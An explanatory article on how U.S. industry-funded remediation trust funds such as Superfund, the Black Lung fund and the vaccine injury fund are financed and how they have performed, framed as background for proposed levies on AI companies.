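# How industry-funded remediation trust funds have performed, and what levies on AI companies could learn from them

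## How does an industry-funded remediation fund work?

An industry-funded remediation fund is a government account that pays to repair a particular kind of harm with money from the industry connected to that harm. The government imposes a levy, a compulsory charge on a product or a class of companies, and earmarks the income, reserving it by law for a stated purpose.

The United States has run three large industry-funded remediation funds for decades. Superfund draws on taxes on chemicals and petroleum to clean up toxic waste sites. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund uses a tax on coal to pay coal miners with dust disease. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund uses a tax on each dose to pay people injured by certain vaccines. Congress also legislated a levy for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps workers who lose their jobs to imports, but the government never collected it. Legislators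 and researchers are now proposing similar levies to make AI companies pay for injuries, lost jobs or safety work.

### From the tax return to the trust fund

All three funds depend on excise taxes, which are taxes on a particular good or activity. For example, companies that make acetylene have owed $9.74 per ton since July 2022, the highest rate in the Superfund chemical tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025).

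The company reports the tax each quarter on Form 720, but it generally has to deposit the money twice a month, before filing the return. The deposit goes into the general fund, the Treasury's main account. At least once a month, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury office that keeps the government's books, moves money from the general fund to the trust fund. The exact amount of chemical tax collected isn't known at that point, so the bureau relies on estimates by Treasury's tax analysts. About five months after the quarter ends, the IRS certifies what companies actually paid and the bureau adjusts the earlier transfers, according to the IRS's *Excise Reporting*, a manual for the staff who track these taxes.

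The Treasury credits the trust fund with an amount based on the tax companies pay. Under Section 9507 of the Internal Revenue Code, Superfund gets "amounts equivalent to" the taxes received, and the coal tax works the same way. The vaccine fund gets less. Companies can deduct an excise tax as a business cost, which lowers their income tax, and under the vaccine section of the U.S. Code (2013) the Treasury subtracts that lost income tax before it credits the fund. If a manufacturer pays the 21 percent corporate rate and bears the excise tax itself, a simple calculation suggests the fund gets about 79 cents of each dollar.

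### Getting the money out

The government can spend money in a trust fund only if Congress permits it through an appropriation. Some appropriations are permanent, and budget officials call spending under them mandatory. Spending is called discretionary when the appropriation lasts a year and Congress has to vote on it again.

*Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that nearly 98 percent of outlays and transfers from such funds needed no further congressional action. Superfund was an exception for most of its history, because chemical taxes stayed in the fund until Congress released them in a yearly spending bill. Congress changed this in 2021 and rewrote the provision in December 2022. Taxes that arrive in one fiscal year now become available at the start of the next without another vote. If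 the acetylene maker pays a dollar of tax in March 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can spend it on a cleanup from 1 October 2026.

Money from the coal industry's black lung fund is paid out sooner. The Department of Labor first decides whether a miner is eligible. The fund then pays if the mine operator has not begun to pay within 30 days, or if no operator is liable. Since 2009, a standing appropriation of "such sums as may be necessary" has covered those benefits, according to the notes to the black lung section of the U.S. Code (2018).

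The vaccine fund has both kinds of permission, mandatory for compensating injured people and discretionary for running the programme. OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund* shows one release by the White House budget office of about $272 million in mandatory money and $15.2 million in discretionary money. A fund split this way can have plenty of money and still process claims slowly, because funding for the staff who handle them depends on a yearly vote, even when the awards do not.

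Congress can keep money from reaching cleanups in several ways. It can let the tax expire, as it did with the Superfund taxes at the end of 1995. If spending from the fund needs a yearly vote, Congress can decline to appropriate the money collected. It can also transfer the fund's money to another purpose. A separate federal fund, financed mostly by a small tax on motor fuel, pays to clean up leaking underground fuel tanks. Congress has ordered $3.7 billion transferred from it to the Highway Trust Fund, first $2.4 billion, then $1 billion, then three instalments of $100 million.

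Congress gave the vaccine fund some protection against diversion of its money. If the fund ever makes a payment that its section of the tax code does not permit, all further transfers of vaccine tax into it stop. A waiver in an unrelated bill cannot prevent this, because only the tax code or a revenue act counts. That makes it difficult to divert the money quietly, though Congress could still change the protection by openly amending the tax code.

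### What a balance is

The vaccine fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025, according to Rizek (2025), *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, a briefing from the agency that runs the programme. Under section 9602 of the U.S. Code (2014), the Treasury secretary must invest whatever a trust fund does not need for current withdrawals, and may buy only interest-bearing obligations of the United States. The cash goes back to the general fund, which pays for government spending of all kinds, and the trust fund holds a Treasury security in exchange.

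The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, describes the securities a trust fund holds as legal claims on the Treasury, much like the securities the public buys. Each one is an asset of the fund and a liability of the Treasury, so the two cancel in the government's overall accounts. To redeem the securities, the government has to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow, according to an older Congressional Research Service primer on trust funds. A fund's balance therefore gives claimants a right to payment without a new tax on the industry, but it does not mean that the government as a whole has saved anything. Interest is also a credit from one federal account to another. In October and November 2025 the vaccine fund took in $30.5 million of interest and $18.3 million of tax.

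The word "trust" can mislead. A private trustee must follow terms that neither the trustee nor the beneficiary can change. But the federal government owns the assets of most of its trust funds and can change their collections, payments or purpose by passing a law. Budget officials call the label "in many cases, arbitrary", citing two life insurance programmes for veterans, only one of which is legally a trust fund.

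Some funds can also borrow from the general fund through repayable advances, which they must repay with interest at the going rate on Treasury securities. The black lung fund may borrow whatever it needs to meet its expenses. Superfund's borrowing is capped at the tax income the Treasury expects over the next 24 months, and the fund must repay everything by the end of 2032. The vaccine fund has no borrowing clause, so if it ran short, claimants would wait and collect in the order their claims became final. An advance only brings future levy income forward, as the Congressional Research Service observes of Superfund, so it suits a fund with a temporary gap. If the levy falls on a shrinking industry, an advance can turn a shortage into a permanent debt.

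### Lawsuits, insurance and general revenue

Governments have other ways to make someone pay for industrial harm. The oldest is the lawsuit, which can charge the cost to the company that caused the harm. This works only if the victim can identify the company, the company still exists and has money, and there is proof linking it to the injury. Superfund starts from this kind of liability. The 1980 act made several classes of companies responsible for cleanup costs, and the trust fund was for sites where none of them could pay. Costs that no one is left to pay are called orphan costs.

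Compulsory insurance arranges funding before claims arise. *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023) describes how coal operators must either buy insurance for their miners' benefits or win approval to insure themselves. Self-insurers must post a bond or other security and have at least three years in business. An insurer can charge a dusty mine more than a clean one, which a flat tax does not do. But insurance protects only people whose employer had adequate cover.

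The remaining option is general revenue, which is tax income that no law reserves for a specific purpose. It is simple and does not depend on the health of one industry, but it leaves the public paying for damage that a particular business caused.

Real programmes mix these. A miner's black lung claim goes first to the operator or its insurer, then to the coal-tax fund. If the fund runs short, it borrows from the Treasury. The government paid claims filed before 1974 from general revenue. Of 13 federal funds that the GAO studied closely, 11 had recently received general revenue as well as their earmarked income.

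Trade Adjustment Assistance serves as the comparison case because it compensates people for an economic harm but has always been funded from general revenue rather than an industry fund. The levy rates in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service, Szymendera and colleagues, and Rizek.

| Programme | Created | What the levy falls on | Who receives the money | Can people still sue the companies? |
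|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | 1980 | Chemicals, at $0.44 to $9.74 a ton; crude oil and imported petroleum products, at 16.4 cents a barrel in 2023 and rising with inflation | Those who clean up contaminated sites; people who fell ill get nothing | Yes. Responsible companies remain liable for cleanup costs |
| Black Lung Disability Trust Fund | 1977 (benefits began under a 1969 law) | Coal, at $1.10 a ton from underground mines and $0.55 from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the price | Disabled miners and survivors whose operator does not pay | In part. Operators owe benefits without proof of fault, but workers' compensation law generally bars negligence suits by their own miners |
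| Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund | 1987 (programme created in 1986) | Vaccines, at 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented | People with a vaccine injury, their families and their lawyers | Rarely. They must file with the programme first, and cannot sue over a vaccine's design |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 1962 | Nothing. The government never collected the import fee that Congress legislated | Workers who lose jobs to imports | No. Selling imports is not a legal wrong |

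Most of these levies charge a fixed sum for each ton or dose. The coal tax is also capped at 4.4 percent of the sale price. When underground coal sells for less than $25 a ton, the cap applies, so revenue falls with the price as well as with the tonnage.

### The arguments about levies

The usual case for a levy is that those who profit from an activity should pay for its damage. Congress created the coal tax so that the industry, rather than taxpayers in general, would pay for black lung benefits. Supporters of the Superfund taxes add that the taxes collect money from companies while they can still pay, in case they are bankrupt by the time they are liable for a cleanup. This seems the stronger argument, because dust disease and buried waste can take decades to come to light, and by then there may be no company left to sue.

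A levy doesn't fall only on "those who profit". Manufacturers and importers typically pass excise taxes on in higher prices, as The Tax Adviser, an accountants' magazine, notes of fuel taxes, so customers bear some of the burden. A defender of the levy can soundly reply that the price should show buyers the product's full cost, but that is a different principle from making those who profit pay.

Earmarking is also supposed to make a promise last. The Congressional Research Service primer reports the view that a trust fund lets one Congress commit later ones, politically though not legally. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay payroll taxes into Social Security so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". His reasoning doesn't apply well to remediation funds. Workers defend Social Security because they expect to collect from it. A chemical company that pays into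 Superfund expects nothing back, so it has good reason to want the tax repealed. The people who benefit, such as neighbours of a dump or sick miners, may have little political power.

The most common complaint about levies is that careful firms pay for careless ones. Companies subject to the Superfund taxes owe them whether or not they have ever released anything hazardous. A company that owes cleanup costs at its own site as well pays more than its share of the damage. A tax per ton also gives a company no reason to take more care with each ton. The complaint is serious where injury depends on a company's conduct, as with waste disposal or mine dust. It is much weaker for vaccines, because a rare reaction can follow a dose that the manufacturer made and tested properly.

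The other main objection is rigidity. Congress fixes a rate and a purpose in one year, and the need changes afterwards. One fund may then build up more than it can use while another borrows, and money cannot move between them unless lawmakers pass a new law. When earmarked money arrives, Congress may also cut the ordinary funding that the same programme used to receive, so total spending rises by less than the levy raises. For fiscal 2025, the EPA proposed to run two of its Superfund programmes on tax receipts alone and asked for no annual appropriation for either.

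### Three tests

A levy can come in on time every quarter and the programme can still fail, so each programme has to answer three questions.

The evidence that a fund has repaired the harm is sites made safe, injured people paid within a reasonable time, and laid-off workers back in jobs at decent wages. Dollars spent are a poor measure, because a fund can spend heavily on lawyers, studies and administration.

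One test of a fund is whether it avoided capture, which happens when its rules, rates or spending are steered to favor a group that it should regulate or serve impartially. The companies that pay into the fund are the most obvious risk, since they gain from a low rate and a narrow definition of harm. Contractors and claimants' lawyers also have money at stake.

One measure of a fund's performance is whether it stayed solvent, meaning it could meet its obligations from its own income and reserves without lasting debt. Early cost estimates are a weak guide to whether a fund will stay solvent. The trade magazine EHS Today reported a GAO finding that black lung benefits had reached $41 billion, against an initial estimate of $3 billion.

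A programme can do well on one test because it does badly on another. One that turns away most claimants can easily pay the rest, so a large balance may reflect either sound financing or harm that nobody has repaired.

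## Did Superfund clean up the sites?

Superfund has stopped people's known exposure to contamination at most of its sites, but it has finished all the work at only about a quarter of them. Congress created the programme in 1980 after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where a landfill had received more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. President Carter declared a state of emergency there in 1978, which led to 900 residents being relocated (Greenstone and Gallagher, *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, 2005).

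### Who is liable

The trust fund is meant for sites where no liable company can pay, so the need for it depends on whom the 1980 law holds liable. It covers a site's current owners and operators, whoever owned or ran the site when the waste was dumped, companies that arranged to send their waste there, and the hauliers who chose the site. The EPA doesn't have to prove that any of them was careless. A company that legally sent drums to a landfill in 1965 can owe money today, because the law also applies to waste dumped before it passed. If the harm can't be divided, the government can generally collect the whole cost from any one of these companies, which then has to sue the others for their shares.

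These rules are harsh, but many of the companies would have escaped liability under a negligence test, because burying industrial waste was common practice until Congress began regulating its disposal in 1976.

### From a report to a deletion

Neighbours, campaigners, states and other agencies report suspect sites to the EPA, and assessors decide which need federal attention. They had completed 55,630 assessments by 30 September 2025, according to the EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. Few of these led to a place on the National Priorities List, the EPA's register of the worst sites.

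Assessors score serious candidates from 0 to 100 under the Hazard Ranking System. In the original version, the score depended on how toxic and concentrated the chemicals were, how likely people were to come into contact with them through water or air, and how many people might be exposed. A site that scores 28.5 or more qualifies for the list.

The EPA based that threshold on its budget. It had narrowed 14,697 reported sites to 690 and could afford to clean up 400, so it ranked the 690 and set the threshold just below the 400th. The agency said at the time that it had not determined that sites below the threshold were safe.

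After public comment the EPA lists the site. Gómez (2025), in *Superfund*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the GAO, described the steps that follow:

1. Investigators measure the contamination and its risks, and compare possible remedies.
2. The EPA publishes a "record of decision" that names the remedy it has chosen.
3. Engineers design the remedy and contractors carry it out, often as several separate projects.
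4. The EPA declares the site "construction complete" when the building work is over and the threats are under control.
5. The state or the responsible companies maintain the remedy, while the EPA checks that it still protects people.
6. The EPA deletes the site from the list once it and the state agree that no further work is needed.

The fund can pay for a permanent cleanup only at a listed site. When a threat is urgent, the EPA can carry out a much faster short-term removal, whether or not the site is listed. It completed 195 of these removals in fiscal 2025.

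### The record

At the end of fiscal 2025 the list had 1,343 final sites, and the EPA had deleted another 459, for a total of 1,802. Deletion is the strictest measure of success. The agency also tracks weaker ones, which its *Superfund Remedial Performance Measures* defines. The EPA figures in the table are for the end of fiscal 2025. The construction figure is older and comes from *Superfund Cleanups and Children's Lead Exposure* (Klemick, Mason and Sullivan, 2019).

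| Measure | What it means | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Human exposure under control | Nobody faces a known unsafe exposure, given how people use the land and groundwater now | 1,505 |
| Groundwater migration under control | Contaminated groundwater is at safe levels or has stopped spreading | 1,191 |
| Construction complete | All physical construction for the whole site is over, even if the water or soil has not yet reached its final cleanup level | 1,195 (in 2017) |
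| Deleted | No further cleanup work is needed | 459 |

A site can count as "construction complete" even if a treatment plant there will have to pump groundwater for years. Sites that had reached this stage by 2017 but were still on the Superfund list had finished construction about 15 years earlier, on average.

The exposure count is out of about 1,870 sites, not 1,343, because it includes deleted sites and some that companies are cleaning up under agreements outside the list. Exposure is under control at roughly four in five. At the others, either people may still come into contact with unsafe contamination or the EPA doesn't have the data to tell. The measure also depends on how a site is used now, so a site can pass with contamination still in the ground as long as nobody lives on it or drinks the water, and it could fail later if that changed.

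Progress in the final stages of the process had become very slow by fiscal 2025, when one site reached construction complete and the EPA deleted one in full from the list while adding three. Deletions have since picked up. In August 2026 the EPA announced that it was deleting six whole sites, according to Water Online's *Trump EPA Announces 11 Major Cleanup Wins At Superfund Sites* (2026).

### Why cleanups take so long

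Many of the cleanup delays that EPA officials described to the GAO had physical causes. When crews find a new contaminant, or discover that a known one has moved through the groundwater, engineers have to redesign the remedy. Heavy rain can also stop work. Polluted riverbeds and harbours are especially hard to clean up, because tides shift the material and the contamination may have several sources.

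Disputes also cause delays. Companies and residents submit complex objections to a proposed listing, and the EPA has to answer them. Communities, local governments and industry then disagree about the remedy.

Cleanup also depends on funding. The programme's workforce fell from 2,859 full-time posts in 2013 to 2,585 in 2023, and its yearly appropriations shrank for most of the period after the Superfund taxes lapsed. Officials told the GAO that fewer sites may have a responsible company able to help pay.

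The GAO did not rank these causes, and officials have an obvious interest in blaming a small budget. But they also said that the sites still on the list were more complex than the earlier ones, which is plausible because easier sites tend to be finished first. The fall in deletions therefore doesn't prove that the programme has become less competent.

### How much do polluters pay?

Companies and other liable parties are doing a large share of the work. At the end of fiscal 2025 they were cleaning up 870 sites under 1,467 agreements and orders, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. Since 1980 the agency has obtained commitments worth $44.2 billion for cleanups and $8.3 billion to repay its own costs.

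These totals are promises, which companies may take decades to carry out, and some of the money comes from taxpayers. At Raritan Bay in New Jersey, builders had used smelter slag and battery casings from NL Industries in a seawall and a jetty, and lead levels rose so much that part of the beach had to close. The $151.1 million settlement in February 2025 included NL Industries, the local township, the state and several federal agencies, so public money will cover part of it.

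The government's role in the programme is still substantial. Of the 69 construction projects that began in fiscal 2025, government led 27 and responsible companies led 20. The other 22 were at federal facilities such as military bases, where the agency that runs the site must clean it up. That year the EPA committed over $766 million from taxes, appropriations, states and settlements to construction and later upkeep.

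Some settlements provide cash for future work. The EPA puts this money into special accounts, which are sub-accounts of the trust fund, each tied to the sites named in the settlement. By the end of fiscal 2025, the accounts had collected more than $8.8 billion and earned $1.1 billion in interest, according to the EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). About $3.7 billion was still available.

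The EPA can't use that balance as a reserve for the whole programme. Money from Raritan Bay, for example, can't pay for an abandoned smelter in another state. More than half of the 1,343 final sites have no special account money, and 5 percent of the open accounts hold about 71 percent of the available funds. When the work at a site is over, the EPA can use what remains to repay its earlier spending there, and it transfers any surplus to the general part of the fund. These transfers had totalled only $97.9 million by the end of fiscal 2025.

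Restricting settlement money to the site it was paid for is reasonable, because a company that settles wants its money to reduce the risk there. But the restriction limits how much of polluters' money can go to orphan costs. Sites with a solvent company to settle with can have years of funding set aside, while the rest compete for tax receipts and appropriations.

### The cost of lawyers

Making companies pay takes negotiation and sometimes lawsuits, and critics of Superfund have long argued that too much of the money goes to lawyers. They usually cite figures from RAND, a policy research institute. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), by Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon, found that insurers spent 88 percent of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs, while very large industrial firms spent 21 percent.

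The gap makes sense because industrial firms were paying for cleanups, while insurers were largely arguing with their own customers over whether old policies covered the pollution, or paying to defend those customers. The 88 percent therefore applies only to insurers' spending, not to all cleanup spending. The estimate also comes from the programme's most contested years. By 2009 the GAO was reporting that Superfund litigation had decreased.

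Defenders of liability reply that it also deters dumping. Unlike a tax per ton, liability for the full cost of any future contamination gives a company a reason to produce less waste and to choose its disposal site carefully.

Deterrence is a good argument for holding companies liable for waste they produce now. It is weaker for waste buried before 1980, because no law can deter what has already happened, and the rules seem most unfair to companies when applied to that waste. Liability for the older waste has to rest on the view that the companies that produced it should pay before the public does. Even for newer waste, it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to liability, because the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 regulates disposal directly.

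### Are the neighbours healthier?

People who live beside a toxic site are often poorer than average and live in older housing, so their health may be worse for reasons unrelated to the site. Health also changes over time, with or without a cleanup. Researchers therefore compare families very close to a site with families a little further away, before and after the cleanup. If the health gap then narrows, the cleanup is the likely reason.

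*Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births to mothers living within 2 kilometres of a site with births to mothers living 2 to 5 kilometres away, in five large states between 1989 and 2003. Before cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects. Because birth defects are uncommon, this relative increase means few extra cases at any one site, though each is serious.

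The evidence on lead is more detailed. Lead damages children's brains and is among the most common contaminants at Superfund sites. Klemick, Mason and Sullivan used the same two distance bands and two decades of blood tests from children under six in six states. Their sample covered 87 sites where lead was a health concern. Including children near sites with little or no lead, it had more than 1.3 million test results.

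Klemick and colleagues compared children living near Superfund lead sites with children further away, counting blood lead above 3.3 micrograms per decilitre as elevated. Before cleanup, children within 2 kilometres of a site were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to have an elevated level than children further out. After cleanup, that gap had closed. Across their models, the researchers estimate that cleanup cut the nearby children's risk of an elevated level by 8 to 18 percent.

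Children near sites with little or no lead also tended to have higher lead levels than children further away, which suggests that some of the exposure came from the neighbourhood, for instance from old paint, and not from the site. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated benefit of cleaning up a lead site shrank slightly.

Cleanup also had a modest effect compared with other causes. It lowered the share of children with elevated lead by 2 to 5 percentage points among those living closest to the sites, while causes unrelated to Superfund lowered the share by about 35 points between 2000 and 2015. All three researchers worked at the EPA, one of them in the office responsible for Superfund. It is therefore reassuring that they included sites without lead, since doing so could have erased the result.

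*The Developmental Consequences of Superfund Sites* (2020) compared siblings among Florida children born between 1994 and 2002, which removes most differences between families. Children who were in the womb while a nearby site was still contaminated had substantially worse cognitive and behavioural outcomes than siblings conceived after the cleanup or after the family moved.

*Systematic Review of the Health and Equity Impacts of Remediation and Redevelopment* (Sinnett, Bray and colleagues, 2022) covered studies from any country but found only 16 that measured people's health after a cleanup. Most showed that children's blood lead fell. The reviewers rated all 16 as weak in design, often because they lacked a good comparison group or because a public health campaign had run alongside the cleanup.

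Many residents fear cancer most, but it is much harder to study because it can take decades to appear and has many causes. Greenstone and Gallagher cite an estimate by Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) that, at the median site, the average cost per cancer case averted was more than $6 billion. They distrust the method because it multiplies uncertain quantities, including the toxicity of each chemical and the number of people exposed to it.

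### Did house prices rise?

Economists often look at house prices because they may reflect everything residents value about a cleanup, including safety, appearance and peace of mind. If buyers care about the cleanup, nearby homes should become more expensive.

The EPA prefers to cite sales by businesses on 739 current or former sites, which it puts at more than $868 billion over 15 years, or over 38 times what the agency spent cleaning up those sites. This is a poor measure of benefit because sales are not profits or wages, many of the businesses would have opened somewhere else, and the comparison leaves out whatever the polluters spent.

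Greenstone and Gallagher compared changes from 1980 to 2000 in areas around the first 400 sites on the list with those in areas around the 290 sites that narrowly missed the 28.5 threshold. The EPA scored the sites before it knew where the threshold would fall, so nobody could have adjusted a score to clear it. The scores were also crude, so sites just above and just below the threshold were probably about equally dangerous. The comparison is therefore close to an experiment that assigned cleanups at random.

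"Does Hazardous Waste Matter?" (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2008) found that changes in house prices, rents, population and the amount of housing near cleaned-up sites were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A cleanup cost $43 million on average, and the paper concluded that the local benefits were probably much lower.

Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011) came to the opposite conclusion in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?* They found that median house values rose by 19 percent in census blocks within 1 kilometre of a cleaned site, and by 5.8 percent within 3 kilometres.

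One reason for the disagreement is distance. Greenstone and Gallagher used the median home price in each census tract, a unit much larger than a block, and looked at areas up to three miles from a site. Few homes in such an area are next to the site, and those tend to be the cheapest, so a large gain in their value may hardly move the median. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins also examined tracts and found a gain of 20.9 percent among the cheapest tenth of homes but no detectable gain above the 60th percentile.

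Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins found a 16.3 percent rise even at the median of the tract. The two studies also measured different events. Greenstone and Gallagher measured the effect of listing a site. Buyers learn from a listing that a cleanup is coming, but it also confirms that the place is dangerous. At many sites, cleanup was still incomplete in 2000. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins measured the effect of deletion from the list, when the cleanup is over.

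The studies also used different comparison groups. Greenstone and Gallagher compared listed sites with near misses, some of which never came close to being listed later. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins argue that these sites were probably in better neighbourhoods, which would make the gains near listed sites look smaller. They compared cleaned sites with listed sites still awaiting cleanup.

That choice leaves the estimates open to bias, because the EPA doesn't finish sites at random. If it moves faster where developers are already interested, rising prices could be the cause of a deletion rather than its result. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins control for fixed differences between neighbourhoods and report finding no sign of this pattern in earlier research, but their design protects against it less well than the near-miss comparison does. Their study is better evidence on how the end of a cleanup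 affects the nearest homes, while Greenstone and Gallagher's is better evidence on how a listing had affected the wider area by 2000.

Cassidy, Hill and Ma (2022) also found local gains from cleanups under the 1976 waste law, with prices rising only for nearby homes and mostly for cheaper ones. Gamper-Rabindran, Mastromonaco and Timmins (2011), in *Valuing the Benefits of Superfund Site Remediation*, found that deletion raised prices in northern New Jersey but detected no effect in the Los Angeles or Boston areas or in southwestern Connecticut.

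A large rise in nearby house prices can still be worth less than the cleanup cost. If homes near a site are worth $120,000, a 19 percent rise is $22,800 each, and it would take nearly 1,900 homes within a kilometre to match a $43 million cleanup. Many sites have fewer homes nearby than that. But house prices reflect only the risks that buyers know about, so they can miss harms such as lead in the blood of children who have never been tested.

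## What happened when the Superfund taxes lapsed and returned?

After the Superfund taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, the EPA ran the programme on the fund's savings for about eight years and then on general revenue, and the budget shrank. Congress brought back two of the three taxes in 2021 and 2022. They have raised much less than the Treasury first forecast, and by fiscal 2026 more than half of the new money went to replacing ordinary funding that Congress had cut.

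### The original taxes

The Superfund taxes began in 1980 as two excise taxes. Refineries and importers paid one on crude oil and petroleum products, at 9.7 cents a barrel by the time it lapsed. Manufacturers paid the other on 42 basic chemicals, at $0.22 to $4.87 a ton. Congress chose those 42 because companies make many other chemicals from them, so it could tax much of the industry at a few points.

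In 1986 Congress extended the chemical tax to imported products made from the taxed chemicals and added a third tax, on corporate income. Companies in every industry paid 0.12 percent of their annual profits above $2 million, measured as alternative minimum taxable income.

The corporate tax raised the most money, though it had the weakest connection to toxic waste. It brought in $3.1 billion between fiscal 1991 and 1995, compared with $2.8 billion from oil and $1.3 billion from chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*. The three taxes together averaged $1.45 billion a year, and general revenue added $369 million.

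### Living off the balance

President Clinton asked Congress to renew the taxes every year. Republican leaders in the House refused unless Congress also removed or loosened the rules on who is liable for cleanups, and the two sides never agreed. The Bush administration then stopped asking Congress to renew the taxes.

The lapse made little difference at first, because the fund held $3.8 billion of uncommitted money at the end of fiscal 1996. Congress kept appropriating about $1.5 billion a year through fiscal 1999, according to *Reinstating the Superfund Taxes*, a commentary by Probst, who has studied the programme for decades. To make the balance last, Congress raised the general revenue contribution from $250 million a year to between $634 million and $700 million in fiscal 2000 to 2002, but the balance still reached zero by the end of fiscal 2003. Two years later the whole appropriation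 of $1.25 billion came from general revenue.

Gómez reported for the GAO in 2015 that Superfund appropriations fell from about $1.5 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2013. After inflation, that was a cut of about 45 percent.

### Did the lapse slow the cleanups?

When money is short, the EPA pays for work in progress before new projects, because a half-finished site can become contaminated again and it is expensive to send crews away and bring them back. Between fiscal 1999 and 2013, the EPA put off 94 projects that were ready to start, about a third of those it considered. Delays can also raise costs, since contamination may spread.

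The 2009 economic stimulus is good evidence that a lack of money was holding these projects back. Congress gave Superfund an extra $600 million, and the EPA started every project that was ready in fiscal 2009 and 2010. Most of the extra money was gone by the end of fiscal 2011. In fiscal 2012, the EPA started none of the 21 projects that were ready. By fiscal 2020, 34 projects were waiting for funds, according to *Superfund Underfunded*, a report by Environment America, which campaigns for the taxes.

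The fall in finished sites is harder to attribute to budget cuts. The number reaching "construction complete" fell from 80 in fiscal 2000 to 13 in fiscal 2013, but Probst puts it at 47 in fiscal 2001, when the budget had barely begun to shrink. Construction projects typically took about three years, so most of that first drop probably had a cause other than budget cuts.

EPA officials blamed the drop in completions on harder sites, a smaller staff and a shortage of sites left to finish. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because completions also fell as a share of the unfinished sites, from 13 percent to 3 percent. Probst told senators that the EPA still needed to work out how much of the delay came from funding, technical problems or uncooperative companies (*Testimony of Katherine N. Probst*, 2017).

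Even if a lack of money slowed the work, the tax lapse was only partly responsible for it. Congress had to approve Superfund spending each year even while the taxes were in force, and after they lapsed it could have kept the budget at $1.5 billion from general revenue but chose not to. In fiscal 2004 and 2005 the president asked for nearly $1.4 billion, and Congress cut more than $130 million from each request.

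Still, the lapse made funding cuts more likely, because Superfund now had to compete with every other programme for general revenue. Appropriations stayed fairly steady while the fund had a large balance and declined as the balance shrank. The lapse probably delayed many new projects, but it explains only part of the fall in finished sites.

### Two taxes come back

Congress reinstated the chemical tax in the infrastructure law of November 2021, at double the old rates. The tax took effect in July 2022 and expires at the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 restored the oil tax from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. The oil tax has no expiry date, and its rate rises each year with inflation.

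Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1995, so after inflation the new chemical rates were about the same as the old ones, and the new oil rate was somewhat lower than the old one. The chemical tax is not adjusted for inflation, so its real value will shrink until it expires.

The corporate income tax, which had raised 43 percent of the tax money in the early 1990s, did not return. Congress had repealed it in 2014. Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, points out in *The Superfund Trust Fund is Growing, not Shrinking* that Congress also dropped an old rule that suspended the taxes whenever the fund's uncommitted balance passed $3.5 billion.

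The infrastructure law also gave Superfund $3.5 billion of general revenue to spend while the chemical tax got going. This money paid for the programme's quickest gain. According to an EPA briefing (2025), the agency used it in fiscal 2022 to clear a backlog of 49 sites with unfunded projects. No money from the new taxes was available until the following year.

### Forecasts and receipts

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, expected about $2.5 billion of Superfund tax revenue to be available in fiscal 2024 and asked Congress for only another $356 million. A year later the EPA reported that about $1.2 billion had come in, which led to headlines that the taxes had raised half of what the government expected.

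That comparison is out of date. In April 2024 the Treasury recertified the receipts at $1.44 billion, according to the EPA, or 57 percent of the forecast. A February 2025 Congressional Research Service summary of the fund still used the first count.

The agencies also assign the same money to different years. The EPA counts taxes in the fiscal year when it can spend them, which is the year after the Treasury collects them. The $1.44 billion is therefore "fiscal 2024" money in the EPA's budget, while Gómez correctly describes it as collected in fiscal 2023.

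The second forecast, $2.17 billion, is harder to match to a year of tax collections. Gómez presents it as an update of the $2.5 billion estimate for fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) compares it with taxes collected in fiscal 2025 and finds a shortfall of 26 percent. But the EPA expected to have that money available in fiscal 2025, so the Treasury would have collected it in fiscal 2024. Compared with fiscal 2024 collections, the shortfall was 33 percent. The table uses the EPA's convention throughout.

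| Collected in fiscal year | Available in fiscal year | Forecast | Certified receipts | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | $2.55 billion | $1.44 billion | 57% |
| 2024 | 2025 | $2.17 billion | $1.46 billion | 67% |
| 2025 | 2026 | $1.59 billion | $1.61 billion | 101% |

The last forecast was accurate, but the government published it in mid-2025, when more than half the fiscal year was over. Receipts of about $1.6 billion are higher than what the old taxes raised in the early 1990s, but after inflation they are worth only about half as much. The Treasury expects $1.71 billion from fiscal 2026.

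### Why the chemical tax fell short

Most of the shortfall came from the chemical tax, which raised $760 million in its first full fiscal year, against a forecast of $1.69 billion, and $557 million in the next, against $1.15 billion. The oil tax came much closer to its forecast, raising $905 million in fiscal 2024 against a forecast of $1.02 billion. It raised $680 million the year before, but over only nine months, so the monthly rate was almost the same.

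*Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024), an article in the trade publication E&E News, reports several explanations for the shortfall. The Treasury said that forecasts for new taxes are often wrong and would improve after a year. A trade group for chemical distributors said its members were struggling with complicated, unfinished IRS rules, and suggested that some importers might have stopped bringing in certain products. The group had not heard of any member changing its business to avoid the tax.

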